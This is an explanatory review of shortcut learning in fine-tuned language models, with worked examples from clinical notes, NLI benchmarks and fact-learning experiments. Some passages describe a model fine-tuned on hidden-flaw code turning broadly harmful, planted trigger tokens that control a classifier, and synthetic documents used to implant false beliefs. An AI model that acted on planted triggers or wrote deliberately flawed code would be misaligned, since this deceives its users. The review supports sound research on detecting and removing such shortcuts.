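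Ordinary fine-tuning stops much earlier. In the example, accuracy stays at 90% from step 1 to step 28, so an engineer who stops when accuracy levels off would stop while the model still relies on the shortcut. The loss would still be falling slowly, but the engineer could easily mistake this for minor final improvements.

If "denies" agrees with the label in every training note, the two weights grow in a fixed ratio of 1 to 0.3, and the clinical feature never supplies more than about 8% of the total. The model gets every training note right but would misclassify any note that breaks the pattern. More training only makes it more confident, because no training note breaks the pattern.

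### When fine-tuning weakens an association

A pretrained model may already link a word to a label before fine-tuning on labelled notes. Suppose the shortcut weight starts at 4 instead of zero, and the clinical weight still starts at zero. The 90% of notes that agree with the shortcut then have almost no loss, while the exceptions have high loss. The average pull on the shortcut weight is −0.08, so fine-tuning reduces it.

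If the clinical weight is zero, the pulls on the shortcut weight from these notes balance at about 2.2. Fine-tuning strengthens an association that starts below that level and weakens one that starts above it. If "denies" were equally common under both labels, the balance point would be zero. Fine-tuning therefore moves an association towards the strength that the labelled data support.

This could explain why fine-tuning narrowed Llama 8B's gap between drinkers and other patients, since the labelled notes include many drinkers with no recorded drug use.

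*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows the opposite case in a chest X-ray model with a component that responds to text printed in the corner of the image. Of 123 images on which the component behaved this way, 121 still showed the problem after the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, and the overall rate went from 61.5% to 62.5%. According to the paper, the problem persists because the printed text varies with the hospital, and therefore with how common disease is there, so the labels never contradict the shortcut.

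A theoretical paper, *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), gives another reason why inherited associations can last. In the simple networks it analyses, training behaves as if it penalised each new feature but not a feature inherited from pretraining, as long as the inherited feature's weight keeps the same sign. This helps when the inherited feature is right, but fine-tuning has no built-in preference for dropping a wrong one, and the paper concludes that wrong features need separate treatment.

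### Simplicity bias

The best-known explanations of shortcut learning date from 2018 to 2023 and come mostly from networks that are tiny by today's standards. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature alone. They built artificial datasets in which each feature could predict the label perfectly on its own, but one needed only a single straight cut while the others needed a boundary of several pieces.

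To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one set of features among the examples and left the rest alone. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but barely changed when they shuffled all the complex ones. The networks ignored the complex features even when added noise limited the accuracy possible from the simple one to 95%. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, the networks used only the digit.

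Simplicity bias probably matters in hospital notes too, because checking for "denies" is simpler than working out what the denial covers. It isn't needed to explain the worked example, where a single cut is enough for either feature and the model learns the shortcut first only because its signal is stronger.

Frequency may matter as well. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, reviews evidence that language models learn how common single words and word pairs are before they learn more complex patterns. It notes that models may learn these patterns first because they are frequent, not because they are simple, since frequent patterns also tend to be simple. "Denies" is both, so ordinary clinical notes can't show which explanation is right.

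*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains when a network should move from a simple feature to a more complex one. It treats learning as compression, so the best rule is the one with the shortest total length, counting both the rule and the corrections needed to recover the labels. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time needs about 0.47 bits of corrections per note. If an accurate clinical rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it gives the shorter total after about 4,300 notes. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, this takes about 25,000 notes, and if the shortcut is always right, it never happens.

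In a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicts. This suggests that more data can help, but only if it includes exceptions to the easy association.

### Gradient starvation

The drop in the clinical feature's pull from 0.15 to 0.07 is an example of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces how much the fully trained network responds to the second:

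$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Here $s_1$ is the strength of the first feature in the training data and $z_2^*$ is the network's final response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens with cross-entropy loss when one feature is stronger than the other and the two overlap in the examples they help classify. The proof treats the network as approximately linear and includes a penalty on large weights, so its setting differs slightly from the worked example, where the network eventually learns the clinical feature if training continues without limit.

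Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a small network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly from left to right, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. They then moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight vertical line to separate them. The network now ignored vertical position, and longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting made no difference.

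Gradient starvation can be harmless or even helpful. If the dominant feature is also reliable on new data, ignoring weaker features keeps the network from learning noise. But starvation favors the dominant feature whether or not it is reliable.

A similar problem can arise when a model learns to write text instead of choosing a label. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), common phrases and routine grammar appear so often that they take up most of the training signal, leaving little for the rare words that carry the meaning.

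### Memorising the exceptions

Unlimited training removes the shortcut in the worked example because the model has no other way to fit the exceptions. A real network has thousands of other features, including misspellings and odd phrases that identify individual notes, so it can memorise the exceptions instead of learning the clinical feature.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using an experiment very similar to the worked example. Their shortcut also agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, while a second, reliable feature always agreed with the label. The shortcut was ten times as strong as the reliable feature, and another 298 features were pure noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time.

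After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified every training example correctly but scored below 50% on the test. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised noise to classify the exceptions. On new examples that broke the shortcut, where the memorised noise didn't help, it was right only about 30% of the time.

Puli and colleagues trace the problem to the logistic loss, which favours solutions that separate the classes with the smallest possible weights. A strong shortcut needs only a small weight, and using noise features to memorise the exceptions to it can add less weight than relying on a faint but reliable feature. The result depends on having many noise features and few exceptions, since memorising more exceptions takes more weight. The model's size was not the cause, because it had fewer weights than training examples.

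### How a few exceptions can be enough

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied what pretraining adds. They fine-tuned two models on MNLI, a set of 393,000 sentence pairs in everyday English with the same three labels as the medical pairs in MedNLI. The models were BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which has almost the same design but was pretrained on ten times as much text. When the two sentences in an MNLI pair share most of their words, the first usually entails the second, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut.

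The HANS test consists of sentence pairs built to expose reliance on word overlap. In one pair, the first sentence is "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the second is "The manager saw the tourists." The second doesn't follow from the first, although all its words appear there.

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT design with no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT, smaller version | 84.5% | 62.5% |
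| RoBERTa, larger version | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Pretraining helped, but Tu and colleagues found that the benefit depended on a few examples in MNLI. Only 727 of its pairs, fewer than one in 500, have a first sentence that contains every word of the second but doesn't entail it. The researchers removed pairs that went against the shortcut, starting with those that had the most word overlap. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs didn't cause a similar drop.

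Training on the same 727 pairs did not improve the network without pretraining. In the terms of the worked example, pretraining probably makes the reliable feature less faint, because the network already represents who did what to whom. A few exceptions are then enough for the network to start using that feature, though they are still necessary.

The timing also matches the example. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on exceptions took more than 15 passes to approach zero. In this case, longer fine-tuning reduced reliance on a shortcut, and stopping when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have missed the later gains on HANS.

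Some exceptions are harder to learn from than others. Tu and colleagues repeated the study with pairs of questions from Quora, where the task is to recognise paraphrases and the shortcut is to assume that questions with the same words are paraphrases. The training data contained 247 exceptions, but the smaller BERT scored only 36.1% on a test made of exceptions, and the larger RoBERTa scored 39.5%. The questions were longer than the HANS sentences and their grammar was more complicated. Even models trained directly on nearly 12,000 of these exceptions reached only about 90% accuracy, while the same number of HANS pairs quickly brought accuracy to 100%. Clinical notes are probably closer to the Quora case, since each exception can have a different cause.

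### How choosing the data can create the association

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that the way people select a fine-tuning dataset can tie an unwanted trait to the task. Their main example comes from earlier experiments by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

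In the causal account, the instructions for producing the data determine both the task (writing flawed code) and the character shown in every example (someone who hides flaws on purpose). Nothing in the training data separates the two. In an earlier control, Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material and the harmful answers did not appear, so the code alone can't explain them.

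Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the trait inside a model using singular value decomposition, which splits a table of weight changes into a sum of simple patterns and gives each one a size, its singular value. They fine-tune with LoRA, which limits the number of such patterns in each table's change to a small number, the rank. If the trait is the same in every example while the task varies, the trait should dominate the largest pattern. They then restart fine-tuning from the original model and block any change along that pattern.

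This worked very well for the flawed code. With incoherent answers excluded, 4.0% of the ordinary fine-tuned model's answers were harmful, while the blocked model gave no harmful answers. The blocked model scored 92.3% on the code task, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary one. In a second test, on bad medical advice, harmful answers to general questions fell from 2.7% to 0.5%, a fivefold drop but only about 18 fewer harmful answers out of 800.

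The third test used a more natural dataset. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, choosing posts so that 70% leaned politically right and the rest were neutral. On unrelated political topics, the probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.34 to 0.47 without the block and to 0.40 with it. In both cases, the model also got worse at giving financial advice, the task it was being trained on. Its answers scored 1.69 out of 5 for substance before fine-tuning, 0.77 after fine-tuning without the block and 0.99 with it.

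The account also fits cases where fine-tuning reduces a bias, as with the drug-use notes, because it is based on surprise relative to the pretrained model's predictions. But the method for finding the trait assumes that the trait influences fine-tuning much more strongly than the task does, so it may find nothing useful when a shortcut is weak or appears in only some examples.

### Cutting the tail of the weight change

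By contrast, Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found shortcuts in the smallest patterns of weight change. They fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters without LoRA, split the weight changes into patterns in the same way, and kept only the largest patterns. They then measured the gap in accuracy between examples that follow the shortcut and examples that break it.

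The gap shrank for all three models on all four natural datasets, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. It shrank most on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which those mentioning certain social groups are more likely to be labeled "toxic". The paper's summary reports a reduction there of up to fivefold, but the largest in its detailed results is 68%, or about threefold. The smallest reduction on any dataset was 23%.

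Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning stores broad task knowledge in the large patterns and less consistent associations in the small ones. A simpler possibility is that removing patterns helps by moving the model a long way back towards its state before fine-tuning, when it hadn't yet learned the shortcut. The best results kept only 5% to 20% of the patterns, although about three-quarters are needed to account for 90% of the total change. Keeping a random selection worked less well, so partly undoing fine-tuning can't be the full explanation, but Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they don't know how much it contributes.

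The reported reductions may also be somewhat optimistic, because Sun and Troitskii chose the best cut-off for each model and dataset by measuring the gap. That measurement requires knowing which examples follow the shortcut, even though cutting the tail does not.

They also tested a perfect shortcut by adding a marker to every negative film review in a training set and to no positive ones. Before fine-tuning, the model judged reviews with 88% accuracy. Afterwards, it scored 51% on a test where the marker was equally common in positive and negative reviews. The reviews still contained the words of praise and complaint that the original model had used, but no training example required the model to keep using them. Keeping only 5% of the patterns in the weight change brought accuracy back to 87%, essentially by undoing the fine-tuning.

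The two 2026 studies differ on where to find a shortcut, perhaps because they examined different kinds of shortcut. A trait that appears in every example should produce a large, consistent change, while a loose association in natural data should produce a smaller one. The training method may also matter, since Sun and Troitskii found that LoRA of any rank did not match the benefit of cutting the tail. Neither team tried its method on the other's data.

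Both methods also rely on the original model being safer than the fine-tuned one. On the drug-use notes, the original Llama 8B had the wider gap, so cutting back the fine-tuning could bring back the unwanted association.

### Planting a single word

Natural shortcuts are hard to study because nobody controls how strong they are, so Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, planted artificial ones. In one experiment, he added a single meaningless token, a date, to film reviews of one class only and fine-tuned a model with LoRA. He then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, and the model classified almost all of them by the date, regardless of the rest of the review. It classified 24,686 as negative when dates had accompanied negative reviews in training, and 24,488 as positive when they had accompanied positive reviews.

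He also varied the rank of the LoRA update and compared accuracy on test reviews that had the planted token in the usual class with accuracy on clean reviews. A larger difference suggests more reliance on the token.

| Planting, in half the reviews of one class | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, country names | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Light, web-page tags | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Light, dates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
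| Heavy, dates | 11.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

With light planting, a higher rank usually increased the difference, though not for dates. With heavy planting, where the added tokens came to 10% of the review's length, a higher rank reduced it. Mateos Salles suggests that even a very small update can encode the shortcut, while the varied clues to a reviewer's opinion require more capacity. He argues that extra capacity sharpens the shortcut when the planted signal is light, but goes to the real clues when it is heavy.

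The measure makes this hard to judge. A model that already gets 96% of clean reviews right can gain at most four points from the token, however much it relies on the token. Higher ranks may have made the models better at the task, leaving less room for a difference. Longer training raises the same problem. With heavy planting and a rank of 1, going from 500 to 30,000 steps reduced the difference for a smaller model from 20.1 points to 5.3, which could reflect less reliance on the token or better accuracy on clean reviews. Putting the token in reviews of the wrong class, as the first experiment did, is a much better test.

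These experiments also show that examples without the planted token can't replace exceptions, where the token appears with the other label. In the light and heavy conditions, half the reviews in the affected class had no planted token, so the model had to learn something about opinions to label them. But neither condition included exceptions, so nothing taught the model to ignore the token.

### Which shortcuts does a model actually use?

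A real dataset may contain many shortcuts that nobody has thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that detects it in a text. Statistical tests keep only the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

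On MNLI, the search found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa only six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence followed by "never" or "no" in the second, even though it had one of the strongest links to a label, with an odds ratio of 10. Rarity may be part of the reason, since a pattern that seldom occurs adds little to the average gradient, but Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test this.

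When people checked 100 of the edited examples, 94 still had the right label. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit. On film reviews, the method found many words linked to a label but none that BERT used as a shortcut. Those words expressed the reviewer's opinion, which is a legitimate reason for the label, and an edit that keeps the opinion has to replace them with something similar.

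Better pretraining reduced reliance on word overlap but not on associations between social groups and toxic language. On HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, RoBERTa scored 74.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 52% for BERT. On CivilComments, where the shortcut is to associate certain social groups with toxicity, RoBERTa's accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy was 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%. More pretraining text can teach a model enough grammar that it doesn't need to rely on word overlap, but the same text may also associate social groups with abuse.

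## Does training on stated facts teach the fact or only which words go together?

An engineer who wants a model to know that a drug treats a disease can fine-tune it on unlabeled sentences that state the fact, and the model learns by predicting each next word. Models trained this way can usually repeat the fact, but they often fail on questions that require them to use it. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that the model takes a shortcut, learning which words go together instead of how the things those words refer to are related. Later experiments confirm the failure but support conflicting explanations for it.

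Testing this with real facts is hard because true statements also make words co-occur. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may know the fact or may only link the words. The difference shows when the most common pairing is wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite Kang and Choi (2023), who found that co-occurrence in the training text often biases a model's answers, especially for rare facts. For example, a model may name Toronto instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" often appears with "Canada".

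### Invented countries, cities and animals

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing facts that no pretrained model could have already learned. They made up 20 countries, each with a capital city that is famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

They then wrote the facts in two ways. The direct text states each fact in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The indirect text has three versions, which imply each fact without stating it. In one, a passage gives four cities a colour each, with Copperton in green, and ends with "The capital city of Andoria is colored in green." The colours apply only within that passage. The other two versions are multiple-choice questions that list four cities and give the letter of the right one.

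Within a colour passage, all four cities appear equally often with Andoria. Across many passages, though, Copperton would still appear with Andoria more often than any other city. It is in every passage about Andoria's capital, while each of the other 19 cities would be in only about one in six if a program picked three of them at random each time.

The bigger change is what the model has to predict. With the direct sentence, it can lower its loss by making "Copperton" likely whenever "Andoria" and "capital" appear. To predict "green" at the end of the colour passage, the model has to identify Andoria's capital and then find that city's colour.

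### Does "not" make a difference?

After fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured two ratios of probabilities. As in a triple, $h$ is the head entity (Andoria), $r$ the relation (capital city) and $t$ the tail entity (Copperton). The comparison ratio sets the right city against a random other city, $t'$:

$$\text{Comparison ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t' \mid r, h)}$$

The negation ratio compares the probability of the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is" with its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not":

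$$\text{Negation ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t \mid \neg r, h)}$$

Suppose a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 0.90 after "is" and "Northbridge" a probability of 0.001. The comparison ratio is 900, so the model has clearly learned something. If "Copperton" still has a probability of 0.85 after "is not", the negation ratio is only 1.06, and the model would complete the denial with "Copperton", which makes the sentence false.

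| Comparison ratio | Negation ratio | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The model has not learned the pair |
| High | Near 1 | The model links the words whatever the sentence claims about them |
| High | High | The model prefers the right city and drops it when the sentence denies the fact |

LLaMA 3 and Gemma, two families of open models, had high comparison ratios after training on the direct text, but their negation ratios stayed close to 1. After training on the indirect text, both showed the pattern in the last row.

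The negation test puts the direct text at a slight disadvantage. The test's opening words match those of one of the ten training sentences, and the model never saw a version with "not", so a low ratio could partly reflect a tendency to complete that sentence. Zhang and colleagues' next questions are better evidence because they test what a model can do with the fact.

### What the models could do with the facts

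The table gives accuracy for LLaMA 3 8B, with five example questions and answers in the prompt. The last column shows what a model would score by guessing among answers of the right kind.

| Question | Direct text | Indirect text | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 58.2% | 98.8% | 25% |
| Reversed: which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% | 5% |
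| Comparison: which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% | 50% |
| Two-hop: which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% | 5% |

The difference between the two kinds of training shows up on two-hop questions but not on simple ones, because two-hop questions require the model to combine two facts that it learned separately. The difference remained in a larger model, LLaMA 3 70B, which scored 35.0% on two-hop questions after training on the direct text and 91.2% after training on the indirect text.

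The multiple-choice result deserves less weight. Two of the three indirect versions are multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues note that training on this format makes the score "meaningless". They don't specify whether the run that scored 98.8% left those versions out. The two-hop result doesn't have this problem, although the 20 countries yield only 20 different two-hop questions.

The model also learned more from the direct text than the paper's title suggests. No sentence in that text mentions both Andoria and lions, yet the model got 38.8% of the two-hop questions right, far more than it would have by guessing, so it could use some of what it learned.

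### Which layers changed

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and LLaMA 3 8B has 32. To find out where fine-tuning had stored the facts, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned parameters with the pretrained ones, one layer at a time, and recorded where accuracy fell. They started from the input end in one run and from the output end in another.

When a model was trained on the direct text, its answers to simple questions depended on changes in the middle layers, while its answers to multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. When a model was trained on the indirect text, its answers to both kinds of question depended on changes in the lowest third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers store word co-occurrence and the lowest third stores facts.

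However, when they fine-tuned only the lowest third of the layers on the direct text, the model still scored 100% on simple questions and only 40.5% on two-hop questions, so the low layers can store the shortcut too. Two-hop questions might also need changes in low layers for a simpler reason. A model works through its layers in order, so it has to identify Copperton early enough to have layers left for finding the lion. If it retrieves a fact only halfway through its layers, that may be too late, even if it has stored it as a fact.

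### Resetting the upper layers

The layer experiment suggested a remedy. Once a model can predict the direct text from co-occurrence, little gradient remains to teach it the fact, a problem called gradient starvation. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model on the direct text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their pretrained values, and trained it again on the same text. The reset raises the loss, so the lower layers keep learning.

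They tried this on the invented facts, on recent changes to Wikipedia facts from the MQuAKE-T dataset, and on 1,000 Wikipedia-based documents. The table shows accuracy on questions that combine several facts.

| Facts and model | Direct text | Direct text with reset | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 8B | 38.8% | 51.2% | 92.5% |
| Invented, 70B | 35.0% | 46.2% | 91.2% |
| MQuAKE-T, 8B | 61.3% | 66.2% | 74.6% |
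| MQuAKE-T, 70B | 77.9% | 80.1% | 85.7% |
| Wikipedia documents, 8B | 30.9% | 33.0% | – |
| Wikipedia documents, 70B | 37.3% | 38.6% | – |

The reset's gains on real text are small, between 1.3 and 4.9 points, but they matter for the explanation because the reset leaves the text unchanged. Where both remedies were tried, the reset achieved between a fifth and a little over a third of the gain from the indirect text, so that share, at least, doesn't come from practice at reasoning.

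### Less co-occurrence or more practice?

The rest of the gain is harder to explain, because the colour passages weaken co-occurrence and also give the model practice in using each fact as a step towards another answer. Finding Andoria's capital and then its colour is very similar to finding Andoria's capital and then its animal. Adding the direct sentences to the indirect text would help to separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues tested each text only on its own. With the texts combined, two-hop accuracy should fall if co-occurrence is harmful, but hold up if the gain comes from practice.

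Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue for practice in using new facts. They taught Qwen3-32B about invented people who had taken over real offices, such as chief executive of a company. A "teacher" copy of the model could read a short story containing the new fact, and a "student" copy learned to give the same answers without the story. Some students trained on questions that asked for the fact directly, and others on questions that used it as a step in reasoning.

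When the students answered without written reasoning, practice questions raised their accuracy from 88.7% to 93.8% on multi-step questions and from 62.5% to 71.9% on questions that combined two or three new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions reached 36.5% on the questions that combined new facts, so learning from the teacher added 26 points and the practice questions added about nine.

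Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tried a version of the same method on 213 two-hop questions about altered facts. Across three models, it raised accuracy from about 30% to between 34% and 38%. Another set of practice questions, written by a language model to exercise the new facts, left accuracy between 27% and 34%. Such practice seems to help a little, but far less than the indirect text, from which LLaMA 3 8B gained 54 points. The comparison is loose because the facts, the models and the form of practice all differ.

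### When practice doesn't carry over

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) came closest to a replication with invented facts, and its result was much less encouraging. It used 693 made-up chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

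Four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy on the 243 held-out chains was no better than chance, even though they had been trained on hundreds of examples of this kind of reasoning about other people.

This is hard to reconcile with the 92.5% that Zhang and colleagues report. One difference is that the colour passages give practice on the facts being tested, whereas Balesni and colleagues gave practice only on different facts. The results could both be right if practice has to involve the tested fact itself.

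Experiments on much smaller networks partly support this. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on symbols standing for entities and relations. The networks learned all the individual facts, but they could use a fact as the second step of a chain only if it had appeared in that position during training. Their lower layers correctly identified the linking entity. But for facts that the networks had seen only alone, the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output, so they couldn't look up the second fact.

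That finding doesn't fully explain why the colour passages worked, since they use each fact only as the first step. A large pretrained model may need less specific practice than a small network trained from scratch.

### The same facts in the prompt

A model that can't reason from a fact after fine-tuning can often do so when the fact is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information through each. In one experiment, the training sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, such as the director of an invented film. The test questions gave the description, and the model had to choose from four names.

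The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same sentences, although guessing would have scored 25%. It preferred other celebrities whose names had come after a description in training. It seems to have learned which names tend to appear in that position and chosen among them regardless of the description.

Lampinen and colleagues then used a model to write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions from the training sentences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the reversed questions rose almost to the level reached when the training sentences were in the prompt. But for simple reversals, the added text can contain the answer in the tested direction, so the model may only be repeating another stated fact.

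They also built a larger dataset, which described 110 categories of animals and objects using made-up words. Ordinary fine-tuning on this dataset did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other sentences supported the same conclusions and so gave the model more ways to reach the answer than an isolated fact would.

### Facts stored in a place or form the model can't use

Models can reason from a fact in the prompt, so two 2026 studies examine whether the problem lies in how fine-tuning stores facts. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for medicine because it used facts from a biomedical knowledge graph. The researchers turned each triple into a question, such as which drug targets a certain protein, and its answer. After fine-tuning, six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters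 recalled about 99% of the facts but answered only 8% to 18% of the two-step questions correctly.

Dai and colleagues then copied the model's internal vector for the first entity from one layer to another while the model was answering. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 32% and 54%. The copying added no new information, so the model must already have held something useful that normally failed to reach the layers where it could help. For Qwen-2.5-7B, copying the first entity's vector raised accuracy from 12.4% to 50.4%, while copying a vector from an unrelated fact raised it only to 19.4%. These figures are upper limits, because choosing the best layers required knowing the correct answers.

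Suppose we fine-tune a model to state that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. When we then ask for her country's head of state, the model often names her old country's head of state or just answers "Japan". According to Shi, fine-tuning has taught the model to output the word "Japan" but has not changed how it represents the phrase "Lena Hart's country" in the layers that look up the head of state.

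To correct this, Shi added a term to the loss that pulls the vector for that phrase towards the model's vector for Japan in the sentence "This is about Japan." The training included no two-hop questions. Accuracy on the 213 two-hop questions rose from about 30% to between 62% and 71%. This was higher than the 51% to 54% that the original models scored on the same chains with their original facts.

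This is strong evidence against the view that the models mainly lack practice. It doesn't test the invented-country result directly, because the model had already learned a lot about Japan but not about Copperton. The two 2026 studies also disagree on a remedy. Dai and colleagues turned their finding into a training method that nearly doubled two-step accuracy on Qwen models, but it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in Shi's tests.

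"Co-occurrence" therefore describes the symptom well. The model has learned to produce a word in a familiar setting, but negating the statement or adding a reasoning step shows that little else has changed. The layer experiments don't show that the model has stored a separate, inferior kind of knowledge, because it would make much the same errors if it retrieved a fact too late or in a form that later layers can't use.

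### Enough varied text can teach a usable fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used far more text than ten sentences in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents about a single false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and were mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

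The model applied such claims in tasks that didn't mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually kept to them when another model argued against them, though claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. Training on varied texts worked better than training on paraphrases of one description.

Plain text can therefore teach a model a fact it can use. But these documents also described the background and consequences of each claim, so they gave many examples of the fact in use. This result doesn't show that 40,000 bare statements would have worked.

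### When the sentence pattern gives the answer

Another weakness of text made from a database is that each relation tends to produce one kind of sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), using pairs of entities from a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia. They gave each relation its own sequence of parts of speech (noun, verb, adverb and so on) and fitted words to it. For the relation between a place and its country, a sentence might state that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. They then fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples.

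In the test, the model had to supply the second entity. Some sentences used the pattern from training, and others used a pattern from a different subject area, such as one for artistic genres with a place and its country.

| OLMo-2 size | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area | Usual pattern, opposite meaning | Reworded, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 42% | 90% | 53% |
| 7B | 92% | 51% | 90% | 75% |
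| 13B | 94% | 40% | 93% | 84% |

Moving a pattern to another subject area roughly halved accuracy, even though the entity pairs stayed the same. Replacing words with their opposites had almost no effect, a result similar to a negation ratio near 1. Larger models handled rewording better, but not patterns borrowed from another subject area.

The experiment's design makes models unusually likely to use this shortcut. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording neutral, so each sentence states only that two things are associated. The sentence pattern is then the clearest clue to which relation is meant, and when a borrowed pattern removes that clue, the correct answer may be ambiguous. The experiment shows that models can tie facts to sentence patterns, but not that they would do so if the words named the relation.

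Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from a public training collection. With synonyms in the instructions, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% on its usual instruction patterns to 48% on others. GPT-4o, which may not have been trained on that collection, fell from 69% to 36%. The researchers counted a pattern as usual if the model had already answered correctly on it, so some drop on other patterns is likely even if the model doesn't link patterns to subject areas.

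### Writing a graph's triples as sentences

The simplest way to train a model on a knowledge graph is to turn each triple into a plain sentence. The triple (cyclophosphamide, treats, cancer) becomes "Cyclophosphamide treats cancer." This sentence puts the head and tail entities side by side, as the direct text about Andoria does. Using one template per relation also recreates the pattern that Shaib and colleagues built on purpose.

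A model trained on such sentences will probably complete them correctly, so a test made from the same templates would show near-perfect recall. That recall would be weak evidence that the model can answer a reversed question or combine the triple with another one. The results from Dai and colleagues suggest that the same is true of medical facts, although they trained on questions and answers, not sentences.

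Learning the relation poorly is especially serious in medicine. If the model learns mainly that the drug and disease names in a `contraindicated_with_disease` triple go together, it may recommend the drug to a patient who should avoid it.

Better training text would name the relation in varied wording, use similar sentence patterns for different relations, and include passages that draw a further conclusion from the fact. The amount of text required depends on how much variety each fact needs. PrimeKG has about 4 million relationships, so ten sentences for each would come to a manageable 40 million sentences, while 40,000 documents for each would come to about 160 billion documents.

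Most real facts should need far less than that. Slocum and colleagues were often overwriting something the model already believed, whereas a medical graph is mostly consistent with a model's pretraining text. Balesni and colleagues found that models could often combine a newly learned fact with one from pretraining, but failed to combine two new ones. So how much a triple adds, and how easily the model can use it, depends on what the model already knows about the drug and the disease.

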